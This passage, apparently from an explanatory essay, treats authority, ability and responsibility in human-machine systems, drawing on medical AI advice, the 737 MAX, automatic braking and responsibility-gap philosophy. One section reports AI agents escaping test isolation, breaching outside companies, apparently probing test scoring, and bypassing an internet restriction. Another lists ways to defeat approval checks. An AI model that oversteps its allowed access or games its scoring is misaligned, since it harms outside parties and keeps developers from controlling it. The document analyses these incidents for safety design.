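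*The first three percentages refer to the first diagnosis on the list.

The list of five diagnoses protected radiologists least from wrong advice, even though doctors often reason by comparing possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete and so discourages people from thinking of other possibilities.

They also argue that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists to spot the AI's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the bare answer. Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, since the AI was right more often when it reasoned step by step. One analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness still found a benefit from the reasoning. Another, restricted to cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, found no significant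 benefit, although it left out the cases where the format might have mattered most.

In one trial, showing physicians the machine's confidence modestly raised their diagnostic scores. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in half the cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

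Three other language models rated each case, so the rating was more like a second opinion than a measure of ChatGPT's own confidence. This probably made it more useful, since a model that is confidently wrong would give its own answer a green light. But researchers had planted the errors, and the other models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. Models trained on similar material can also miss the same errors, in which case three green lights would add little evidence that an answer was right.

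People who decide before they see the advice have their own answer to compare with it. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first therefore reduces errors of commission but also leads people to reject more good advice.

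The value of having doctors hold on to their first answers depends on who is usually right when they and the AI disagree. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right in 71 per cent of the disagreements, so making the dermatologists keep their first answers would have lost more correct diagnoses than it saved. A hospital could measure the same proportion for its own staff and software before choosing a procedure. It would also have to weigh the two kinds of error separately, because taking a biopsy of a harmless mole does far less damage than sending a patient with a melanoma home.

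## What happens when ability and authority do not match?

The Patriot crews and the radiologists had the permission and the means to act, but went wrong because a machine gave them bad information. Other failures occur because one party has the permission and another has the means. A person may still have the right to stop a machine but be unable to do so in time. A car may be able to prevent a crash, but its designers may allow it only to sound a warning. An AI agent may be able to access systems that nobody has permitted it to use. When a person and a machine both have the means and the permission, they can work against each other.

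### Vetoes that come too late

Suppose a chemical plant's control system announces that it will open a valve in ten seconds unless the operator objects. The operator needs three seconds to notice the message, twelve to check the pressure in the next tank and one to press the button. The manual gives the operator the final say, but the valve will open before the operator finishes checking. The operator could veto in time only by objecting without checking, and managers would not tolerate that for long.

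A veto of this kind is nominal. The rules grant it, but the person can seldom use it to stop a mistake, so it breaks the rule that authority should not exceed ability. Its real value depends on two probabilities:

share of errors stopped = P(person recognises the error) × P(person acts in time, having recognised it)

An operator who recognises 60 per cent of errors, and acts in time on half of those, stops 30 per cent of all errors. That may be well worth having, but a designer may treat the operator's veto as if it stopped nearly all errors, and so leave out another safeguard.

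Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision provides only "a veneer of human oversight". They accept that a person in the loop can exercise real control, but want designers to justify that claim for each system. Where a process is too fast for people, engineers can set limits in advance and have the machine enforce them, as they do for fuel injection in engines. This works only if they can foresee the situations in which the limits must apply, which is much easier for fuel injection than for a general-purpose AI agent.

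### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on pilots' ability to intervene when it designed the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). It lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. MCAS took the angle from a single sensor. On both flights the captain's sensor was wrong, reading about 20 degrees higher than the other sensor on the Lion Air aircraft and 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian aircraft.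 MCAS therefore pushed the nose down unnecessarily.

Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS's movement of the stabiliser with electric switches on the control wheel. But as long as the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS would tilt the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). This happened to the Lion Air crew more than 20 times in six minutes. They had the authority to correct MCAS throughout and countered almost every movement, but did not fully counter the last few.

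The crew could also have used two cutout switches to cut power to the motor that moved the stabiliser. On the aircraft's previous flight, with the same sensor error, a different captain did this. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off for good and the crew adjusted the stabiliser with a hand wheel until they landed. A crew could therefore save the aircraft without knowing what was wrong with it. Neither crew had much chance of knowing, because the flight manual and the pilots' training did not mention MCAS, according to Indonesian investigators cited in HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

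Boeing had rated the hazard of MCAS activating wrongly as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement, correct it immediately and follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser. This assumption followed US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator, but it only moved the stabiliser and did not simulate the failed sensor, so the pilots did not face the other effects of the failure.

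On all three flights, the faulty sensor set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's speed and altitude readings disagree with the co-pilot's. Each alert pointed to a different problem. The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Boeing had in effect set both probabilities in the veto formula close to one, based on tests that left out much of what makes the error hard to recognise. According to a US House Transportation Committee report, Boeing had also rejected an indicator light for MCAS.

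The Ethiopian crew had more information. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that after the first crash, regulators ordered airlines to give pilots written instructions from Boeing but did not require formal training. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them after the second MCAS movement, but by then switching off the motor was no longer enough.

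| Stage of the Ethiopian flight | What the crew had permission to do | What limited their ability |
|---|---|---|
| After take-off, before MCAS acted | Fly by hand, reduce thrust, follow any checklist | A false stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings |
| First two MCAS movements | Trim electrically, or switch off the motor | MCAS acted again five seconds after a correction, and the first correction was only partial |
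| Motor off | Turn the trim wheel by hand, pull the column | The nose was still too heavy, and high speed increased the forces needed |
| Last 32 seconds, motor apparently on again | Trim electrically | The crew made only two brief inputs, and MCAS acted again five seconds later |

The cutout switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the crew's electric trim, the easiest way to undo what MCAS had done. Separate controls could have let the crew stop the software and keep the motor. Without the motor, they had to rely on their own strength, and the Ethiopian investigators, quoted by AirInsight, described the forces as "physically unmanageable by both flight crew members".

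Investigators disagreed about how much the crew could still have done. The Ethiopian final report gave MCAS activation as the sole probable cause, and the US and French investigators took the unusual step of publishing separate comments, according to Flightradar24. The NTSB argued that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft, and that Boeing had informed all operators about MCAS four months earlier. BEA (2023) agreed that MCAS had contributed to the crash but wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's performance. AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023) describes how BEA pointed out that the captain had used too little electric trim and had not reduced thrust when the speed became excessive.

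These criticisms show that the crew had some ability at the start, when more trim or less thrust would have kept the forces lower. But a procedure that works when pilots carry it out promptly shows only that a crew could have survived, not how many ordinary crews would choose it while several alarms competed for their attention. The NTSB said Boeing had failed to examine this.

Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to act only once each time the angle became too steep. Boeing also limited how far MCAS could push the nose down, so that pilots could always overcome it by pulling the column. This last change addressed the mismatch most directly, because the pilots' authority to overrule the software no longer depended on how quickly they found the right switch.

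### When the machine can act and the person cannot

Some accidents happen because a machine detects the danger but isn't allowed to act, so the 737 MAX case doesn't show that machines should never be able to act against the pilot's wishes. A Japanese institute that studies road accidents examined 359 head-on and rear-end collisions from 1993 to 2001 and found that the driver had neither braked nor steered in 37.9 per cent of them. The sample leaves out drivers who reacted in time and avoided a crash, so it doesn't show that over a third of drivers freeze in an emergency. But it does show that in many crashes the driver would gain nothing from having the final say.

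Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese engineer who studies how people work with machines, argues from such cases that the principle "the human must be in command" cannot hold at every moment. He compares two emergency braking systems. Both warn the driver and tighten the seatbelts, but only the second applies the brakes if the driver responds too late. If the driver never responds, a car with the first system crashes without braking.

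The argument does not require the machine to be infallible. Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, of the ten-level scale, analysed cases in which the computer's judgment might be wrong, and found that it should still act by itself in some of them. A simplified version of the reasoning uses four quantities:

- p is the probability that the machine's alarm is right.
- r is the probability that the person would respond in time to a real danger.
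- H is the harm if nobody averts a real danger.
- F is the harm from a false activation.

If the machine always averts a real danger, and the person never reacts to a false alarm, then letting the machine act does less harm on average when:

(1 − p) × F < p × (1 − r) × H

Suppose nine out of ten alarms are right and a needless stop does one-fiftieth of the harm of a crash. The machine should then brake unless the driver has a better than 99.8 per cent chance of responding in time. If a false activation were as harmful as the danger itself, the threshold would fall to about 89 per cent, and a well-trained person might do better than the machine. An unnecessary stop usually just annoys the driver, while unnecessary MCAS movements repeatedly pushed the aircraft towards the ground. The same principle can therefore support automatic braking and count against the original MCAS.

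Inagaki also applied the argument to take-off. If an engine fails, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed and continue if it is above, because at higher speeds the remaining runway is too short. He calculated the expected losses when an engine alarm might be false and the pilot might hesitate, and found that the pilot should decide when the alarm comes well below the critical speed. When it comes so close to that speed that neither pilot nor computer could begin stopping in time, the computer should have the authority to continue the take-off. At speeds in between, who should have authority depends on the details. In a flight-simulator experiment, a display that told pilots whether to go or abort improved their decisions, but some pilots with full authority still ran off the runway because they had too little time. None did so when the computer could take over.

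Fighter aircraft provide the clearest example of a pilot who cannot act. Hard turns can drain blood from the brain and make a pilot lose consciousness while the aircraft dives. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not respond to the warning, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016, a student pilot blacked out over Arizona, and the system recovered his aircraft while his instructor was shouting at him over the radio to pull up.

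By the early 2020s, the system's developers credited it with saving about a dozen pilots. Such counts depend on judging what would have happened without the system, and a few of those pilots might have recovered by themselves. But the system acts only at almost the last moment, so they had little time left to do so. Acting late also limits false activations, because a pilot flying low on purpose will normally have pulled up by then.

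Jessica Cicchino (2017), of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared crash rates for cars with and without collision-avoidance systems. Cars that only warned the driver hit the vehicle in front 27 per cent less often than similar cars without the system. For cars that also braked automatically, the reduction was 50 per cent. This was not a randomised trial, and people who paid for the equipment may have driven differently. Still, the gap between the two systems would be expected from Inagaki's argument, since the main difference between them is permission to brake. In 2024 the US road safety regulator forecast that requiring automatic braking in all new cars would save at least 360 lives a year.

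Cicchino also found that cars with automatic braking were hit from behind 20 per cent more often, probably because they sometimes stopped harder or more suddenly than the driver behind expected. Some of those stops will have been necessary, so the figure does not measure false activations alone.

Critics of machine authority can point to worse cases. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising over the Indian Ocean when one of its three air-data units sent false readings of angle of attack, the measurement that MCAS used. The flight computers compared the three units, but their method could not handle this pattern of errors, and they pushed the nose down twice. The captain pulled back, but the aircraft did not respond at first. At least 119 people were injured, many by hitting the ceiling. Adding sensors reduces the risk of a false activation but does not remove it, and a machine with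 this much authority can hurt people who were in no danger.

Overreliance is another risk. Japanese regulators at first wanted automatic brakes only to soften crashes, fearing that drivers would stop paying attention if the brakes could prevent crashes altogether. A government task force later rejected that reasoning, arguing that few drivers would rely on emergency braking because they seldom see it work and gain nothing useful from the few seconds in which it acts. This was a guess about behaviour, but Cicchino's figures partly support it. Crash rates fell with automatic brakes, even though those rates included any crashes caused by extra carelessness.

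### Agents that can do more than they may

A safeguard is wasted when a car could have braked but was not permitted to. The same mismatch is dangerous when a system is able to do something it should not do. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, AI agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked.

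At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed a restriction on internet access and used an outside chatbot.

Nobody had authorised the agents to do any of this. A developer can withhold authority by giving an agent a rule, such as an instruction to stay within the test systems, or by building a barrier, such as a network with no route to the outside. A working barrier removes the agent's ability as well as its permission. If the barrier has a gap, only the rule remains, and it restrains the agent only if the agent understands and follows it.

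People often have more ability than authority too. A locksmith could open most of the doors in a town, but conscience, the law and the effort involved help prevent it. Effort limits software much less, because hundreds of copies can try at once. So a rule without a barrier is a weaker safeguard against an agent than against a locksmith, even if the agent breaks rules no more often than a person would.

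The known incidents are too few to establish how often agents exceed their authority. Not all of them are evidence of disobedience, since a model in a misconfigured test may have had no clear sign that a system was real. But in each case the developer's description of what the agents could reach was wrong, and the error became visible only after the agents had reached it.

### When both can act and they disagree

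Giving both parties the ability and the authority avoids these mismatches but allows them to act against each other. On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya in Japan when the first officer accidentally triggered the "go-around" mode, which abandons a landing and climbs. The crew then engaged the autopilot while the first officer kept pushing the control column forward to continue the descent. In that mode, pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot, which tilted the stabiliser further in the opposite direction to raise the nose.

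The pilots and the autopilot were both permitted and able to control the aircraft's pitch. The design gave neither priority, so the result depended on the strength of the control surfaces. By the time the pilots gave up the landing, the stabiliser was so far out of position that the aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Airbus had offered airlines a modification that let pilots disconnect the autopilot by pushing the column, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

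A designer can decide in advance whose action prevails in such conflicts. In driving experiments that Inagaki describes, the car tried to stop unsafe manoeuvres, such as a lane change into the path of a faster vehicle. Under "hard protection", drivers could not override the car. This prevented collisions, but some drivers did not accept it, mainly because the car acted against their intentions. Under "soft protection", drivers could override the car, and some crashed because they misunderstood why it had intervened.

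Blaming those drivers would be unfair because they could not see a vehicle that the car's sensors could detect. But the driver may also have information the car lacks, for example that a police officer is waving traffic into the other lane. So neither the driver nor the car is right often enough to deserve priority in every disagreement. For TCAS, regulators solved the problem with a fixed rule that every pilot learns. Private drivers have far less training and less time, so a car that takes priority needs to make the reason obvious at once, or the driver may fight it.

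### Who can make an action happen alone?

So far, each mismatch has involved a known person and a known machine. In larger organisations, many people and programs have some power over an action, and it can be hard to tell whose consent is necessary. It is more precise to ask which groups could make the action happen without anyone else's consent, and which of those groups are as small as possible.

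Suppose a company pays its suppliers through a program that releases each payment once two of the company's three managers, Ana, Ben and Carla, approve it. Dev, the administrator, maintains the program but has no right to approve payments. The company's rules require two managers to approve every payment, but whether this holds in practice depends on what Dev can change.

| What Dev can change | Smallest groups that can make a payment |
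|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Any two managers |
| The number of approvals required, but not below one | Any two managers, or Dev with any one manager |
| The managers' passwords | Any two managers, or Dev alone |
| The managers' passwords, if Eva in security agrees | Any two managers, or Dev with Eva |

In the third row, Dev resets Ana's and Ben's passwords, logs in as each of them and approves the payment from both accounts. The program applies the two-person rule correctly, but one person has satisfied it. Dev has no execution authority over payments, but can obtain it through the right to update accounts, which is a form of change authority. Hiring a fourth manager would not help, because Dev could reset that manager's password too. Requiring Eva's consent helps, provided that Dev cannot also reset her password.

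Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, turn this reasoning into a formal method. Their August 2026 preprint has not been through peer review, and they work for a security company, Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology. The method starts by listing every way w in which the action could occur, including through updates, password recovery and maintenance access. For each w, it then lists the independent parties whose choices are needed, written Req(w). A group X can make the action happen if:

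Req(w) ⊆ X for at least one w

The smallest sufficient groups are the sets Req(w) that contain no other such set. In the third row of the table, the possible sets include {Ana, Ben}, {Ana, Carla}, {Ben, Carla} and {Dev}. {Ana, Dev} could also make the payment, but it is not a smallest sufficient group because Dev can make the payment alone. People or machines under common control count as one party, so three approvers whose passwords one department can reset may count as one approver.

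The preprint also distinguishes four ways to defeat a check. Dev could change the check's rule by lowering the number of approvals required, satisfy the check by using the managers' accounts, disable it, or avoid it by paying through a maintenance tool. Blocking one of these leaves the others open. Suppose the bank adds a clerk who phones Ana before releasing any large payment. If Dev can change the phone number on file, and the clerk releases the money whenever the person who answers says yes, Dev can satisfy that check too. The clerk's veto is then nominal, even though the clerk has plenty of time to use it.

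In one case, Wu and colleagues apply the method to their own company's protocol. The normal route needs five independently controlled parties, but a route that involves replacing a certificate, the digital credential that proves a party's identity, needs only three. They deserve credit for reporting this, and they leave open whether anyone could bypass the protocol's final check in a deployed system. Their other cases are constructed examples, so they show that the method can distinguish between designs but not that using it prevents incidents. The mathematics is simple, and they don't claim it is new. The hard part is listing every route, since one forgotten maintenance account can make the answer wrong.

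Even an incomplete list can be useful if it covers what people and machines are able to do as well as what they are permitted to do. On the original 737 MAX, MCAS alone could push the nose down, acting on one faulty sensor. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents could reach an outside company without any person's consent, although the test's design assumed they could not. A list of permissions alone would have missed that ability.

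Control over the records needs to be checked separately from control over payments, because it affects what people can learn later. After Dev has used the managers' accounts, the payment log lists Ana and Ben as the approvers. If Dev can also delete the entry for the password resets, an investigator will find a record that looks complete and wrongly shows that Ana and Ben approved the payment.

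## How much of an outcome can be attributed to the person?

Even a complete and honest record of who did what does not show how much of the outcome can be attributed to any one person. Suppose a computer raises a drawbridge when a ship approaches, but only after an operator has checked a camera image and confirmed that the road is empty. One evening the image freezes on an empty road. The operator confirms, the bridge rises, and a cyclist on it falls and breaks a leg. The maintenance manager had known for weeks that the image sometimes froze, but had put off the repair to save money. The director of the company that runs the bridge did not know about the fault, but she has to explain the accident to the city council.

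The operator contributed causally, because the bridge would have stayed down if he had not confirmed. The manager bears most of the moral responsibility, or blame, because he knew of the danger and could have removed it. The director is accountable, because she must answer to a council that can end the company's contract.

The operator helped to cause the accident but deserves little blame for it, because the image looked just as it would have on a safe evening. The director must answer for something she neither did nor knew about, which can be reasonable because it gives her a motive to find out about faults before they hurt anyone. Causing an accident, deserving blame for it and having to answer for it are separate, and people make mistakes when they infer one from another, for example when they take the operator's press of the button as proof that he is to blame.

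### Matthias's responsibility gap

Someone deserves blame for the drawbridge accident because the manager knew about the fault. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines will cause harms for which nobody is in the manager's position. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. This requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
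2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine behaves, and an operator who follows the manual can predict what it will do.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour during use, in response to what it encounters.
4. Its manufacturer and operator therefore cannot predict everything it will do, even in principle.
5. Neither of them has enough control over the unpredicted behaviour to be responsible for it.
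6. The machine cannot bear responsibility either.
7. Society will not give up such machines, because they are too useful.

Matthias concluded that society faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

The premise about learning during use fits most language models poorly, because they stop learning once a company releases them, apart from occasional updates. But the argument still applies to them, since they are too complex for their makers to predict every output.

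The step from unpredictability to a lack of responsibility is more doubtful. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground cannot predict whether it will bite or which child it will bite, but they are still responsible if it does, because they knew the kind of harm that might follow and could have kept the dog on a lead. Matthias's argument applies only to harms that nobody could have foreseen even in this general way.

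### Can anyone close the gap?

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, responded to arguments like Matthias's by saying that responsibility depends on human choices as well as on the technology. A company decides whether to release a machine that it cannot fully predict, how to test it and where customers may use it. If nobody is responsible for what the machine does, that is because people failed to assign the duties.

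This reply works well against a careless company, but less well against one that tested its product thoroughly, limited its use and watched for problems, and whose product still hurt someone in a way no expert had imagined. Johnson's supporters can say that such a case is an accident, like a healthy tree falling in a storm. A defender of Matthias can answer that the company, unlike the tree's owner, created the risk and profited from it. That is a good reason to make the company pay compensation, but a company can owe compensation without having done anything wrong. A gap in blame can therefore remain even if every victim is compensated.

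Another reply is that people can take responsibility in advance. In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of high enough rank could agree to answer for what an autonomous weapon does, even without any closer causal link to its actions. The agreement guarantees that someone is accountable, and a general who has to sign it may examine the weapon's test results more carefully. But signing does not make someone guilty of an act they could not foresee. An officer who signs under pressure would also be a scapegoat, so the arrangement is fair only if the general is free to refuse, or to withdraw the weapon later.

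Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence* (2021) that the debate had treated at least four problems as one. Slightly different versions of the drawbridge story can illustrate each of them.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise at the drawbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Nobody knew, or should have known, that the image could freeze |
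| Moral accountability | People who can explain to each other why they acted as they did | The operator cannot explain why he trusted the system, because he does not understand it |
| Public accountability | An explanation that citizens can demand from public bodies | The supplier keeps the software secret from the council |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they should prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do so | The engineers think safety is the operator's job, and the operator thinks it is theirs |

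Matthias's argument mainly concerns culpability. The other gaps can arise even when a machine is entirely predictable, and they need different remedies. Publishing the software would help the council but would not make the engineers aware that safety was their job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore reject both the view that the gap is inevitable and the hope that a single technical or legal fix will close it.

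Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, go further and argue that responsibility arises from the whole arrangement of people and devices and cannot belong to separate actors. Their example, a composite of several observations, is a boy with a handwashing compulsion whose family may join a trial of a sensor wristband. The wristband would detect stress and prompt him to use what he has learned in therapy. The therapists would depend on sensor data that they barely understand, and on parents and technicians whom they do not control. The boy cannot fully control his compulsion.

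Kropp and Renner are right that nobody in the example controls everything, but that does not mean nobody in particular should have to answer for the outcome. If the wristband gave harmful prompts, the parents would need to know whom to call. Kropp and Renner's own definition attaches accountability to an agent who is answerable for past conduct. Many people can contribute to an outcome while one of them has the job of explaining it, as the bridge company's director does.

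### The moral crumple zone

People can also wrongly blame a human who had little control over an automated system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such cases. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the command to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Misled by this and other readings, they cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Blaming the accident on "operator error" correctly describes what the operators did but leaves out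 why they did it.

Elish also discusses the harder case of Air France 447. Poor training and misleading warnings hampered the pilots, but the aircraft still responded to their inputs, so it is not obvious that they had little control. An operator can make a real mistake and still receive blame that belongs to others. Showing that this has happened requires an estimate of how much control the operator had, which the metaphor does not provide.

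In a 2020 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how observers divide blame for a crash. Participants judged hypothetical cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, such as steering the car off a safe course into the pedestrian, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine shared the car and both made mistakes, because the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

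Elish's theory predicts this pattern, which appears in the typical accident under supervision, where a machine makes an error and a person fails to catch it. Awad and colleagues warned that, as a result, the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars.

However, observers do not always favour the machine. Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022) found that people blamed the automation and its makers more for a crash it had caused than they blamed a driver for causing an equally serious one. The two results are compatible, since people may judge a machine harshly when it fails alone but shift their attention to the human when the human also makes an error. Both studies used short descriptions of imaginary crashes, so they do not show how a jury would judge after weeks of evidence.

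### Measuring the person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to estimate a person's causal contribution. They want designers to be able to compare it with "role responsibility", the duties for which the person has to answer. Their measure is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who already knows all of the machine's variables:

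share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the whole system carries out, and Y stands for everything the machine measured, concluded and selected. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an action that happens with probability p and otherwise does not, it is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when both outcomes are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known. The person's share is 0 if the machine's variables fully determine the action and 1 if the action is independent of them.

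Suppose a program recommends that a hospital admit half of the patients who arrive and send the other half home. A nurse makes the final decision and follows the program 95 per cent of the time, whichever option it recommends. Half of the patients are still admitted, so H(Z) is 1. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the nurse's decision with 95 per cent confidence, which leaves an uncertainty of:

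−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29

The nurse's share is therefore 0.29. It would be wrong to read this as 29 per cent of the decisions, since she departs from the program in only 5 per cent of cases, or as 29 per cent of the blame for a bad one. The share rises steeply with the first few departures:

| How often the nurse follows the program | Her share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
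| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |

The bottom row shows a problem, because a nurse who ignores the program and the patients and flips a coin has a share of 1. This correctly describes cause, since the coin she chose to flip determines every decision, but it would be absurd to praise her as the most responsible nurse in the hospital. A nurse who always does the opposite of what the program recommends has a share of 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict what she will do.

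A careful nurse's share may also be low. Suppose half of the patients need admission, the program judges 97 per cent of patients correctly, and a nurse who never looks at its recommendations judges 98 per cent correctly. If their errors are independent, the two agree in about 95 per cent of cases, and her share is 0.28, almost the same as that of the nurse who mostly follows the program. The formula measures how well the machine's variables predict the action, so it does not distinguish between a person who copied the machine and one who reached the same decision by looking at the patient.

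If the program broke down and began to recommend at random, the careful nurse would still be right 98 per cent of the time, but the other nurse would be right only about half the time. A score from ordinary days does not predict this difference, because the measure assumes that the system keeps behaving as it has so far. Douer and Meyer state this assumption and advise caution where it does not hold. They also assume that no random faults occur inside the system. If a sticky button sometimes blocked the nurse's choice, the formula would attribute the resulting uncertainty to her.

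These objections count against using the measure to judge a person, but its main purpose is to help designers find out whether a person adds anything to what the machine already does. It is an average over future events. For a single past event, Douer and Meyer discuss another model, which gives each party a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party's choice. At the drawbridge, N is zero for both the operator and the computer, because either could have kept the bridge down, so both score 1. If two operators had each been able to raise the bridge alone and both had done so, each would score ½. The scores show whose choice mattered, but they do not divide the outcome between the parties.

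Douer and Meyer applied their measure of a person's share in an outcome to a mathematical model of a weapon system. The machine classifies each object as a target or not, and the person has the final say. Each has a sensitivity, which is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average signals they get from targets and from harmless objects. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, a rational person relies on it so much that their share falls below 20 per cent. If it is more than three times as sensitive, their share is close to zero. A person can therefore have the authority to stop every shot but have almost no influence on which shots the system fires.

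In this model it makes no difference whether the machine waits for approval or fires unless the person objects, but only because the model leaves out time and therefore operators who fail to respond.

### The responsibility people take and feel

People may not rely on a machine as rationally as the model assumes. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested this with 60 students who played quality inspectors. The students saw rectangles of different lengths and had to reject those that probably came from a defective batch, whose rectangles tended to be longer. A coloured signal showed how a classification system had classified each rectangle. Half of the students had a harder version of the task, and every student worked with both a less accurate and a more accurate system.

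| Student's ability | System's ability | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |

The students' behaviour followed the predicted order, but those with low ability relied far too little on the better system. They contributed nearly four times as much as the model recommended. As a result, they and the system together distinguished good items from bad ones less well than the system would have alone. Increasing a person's share of an outcome can therefore make the outcome worse.

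In a second experiment, 30 students with low ability used two systems that were equally sensitive but set to different priorities. The first weighed errors as the students did. The second caught nearly every defective item but also flagged 65 per cent of the good ones. The students' measured share was 43 per cent with the first system and 85 per cent with the second, compared with predictions of 12 and 73 per cent. A supervisor may thus contribute more because the machine's designers had different priorities, even if the machine is better at telling good items from defective ones.

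Across the six conditions, average predicted and measured shares correlated at 0.98, and average measured and felt responsibility at 0.94. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because they rest on only six averages and a correlation can be high even when one predicted share is 12 per cent and the measured share is 46.

Students' sense of responsibility also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed. If this holds outside the laboratory, a company that exaggerates its product's accuracy might make users feel less responsible without changing what they do. However, students were asked how far they had relied on the system and whether they could have done as well without it, which is closer to measuring a feeling of contribution than guilt. Their mistakes in judging rectangles also harmed nobody.

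Douer and Meyer also asked whether another person using the same system would remain responsible for the classification. In the first experiment, agreement averaged 5.9 out of 7 for the less accurate system. For the more accurate one, it averaged 5.0 among students with high ability and 4.3 among those with low ability. People who had just done the job themselves held another person less responsible when the machine did more of the work. Observers who read about a fatal crash may make less allowance for the machine's role, because they have seen only the result.

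### Meaningful human control

Measures of contribution do not show how much influence a person ought to have. The idea of meaningful human control, which came from the debate about autonomous weapons, was an attempt to state such a requirement. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues tried to make these conditions usable for engineers in *Meaningful human control* (2022).

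- **Tracking:** the system, including its people, responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation.
- **Tracing:** the system's behaviour and possible effects can be traced to at least one person who designs or uses it and who properly understands it, both technically and morally.

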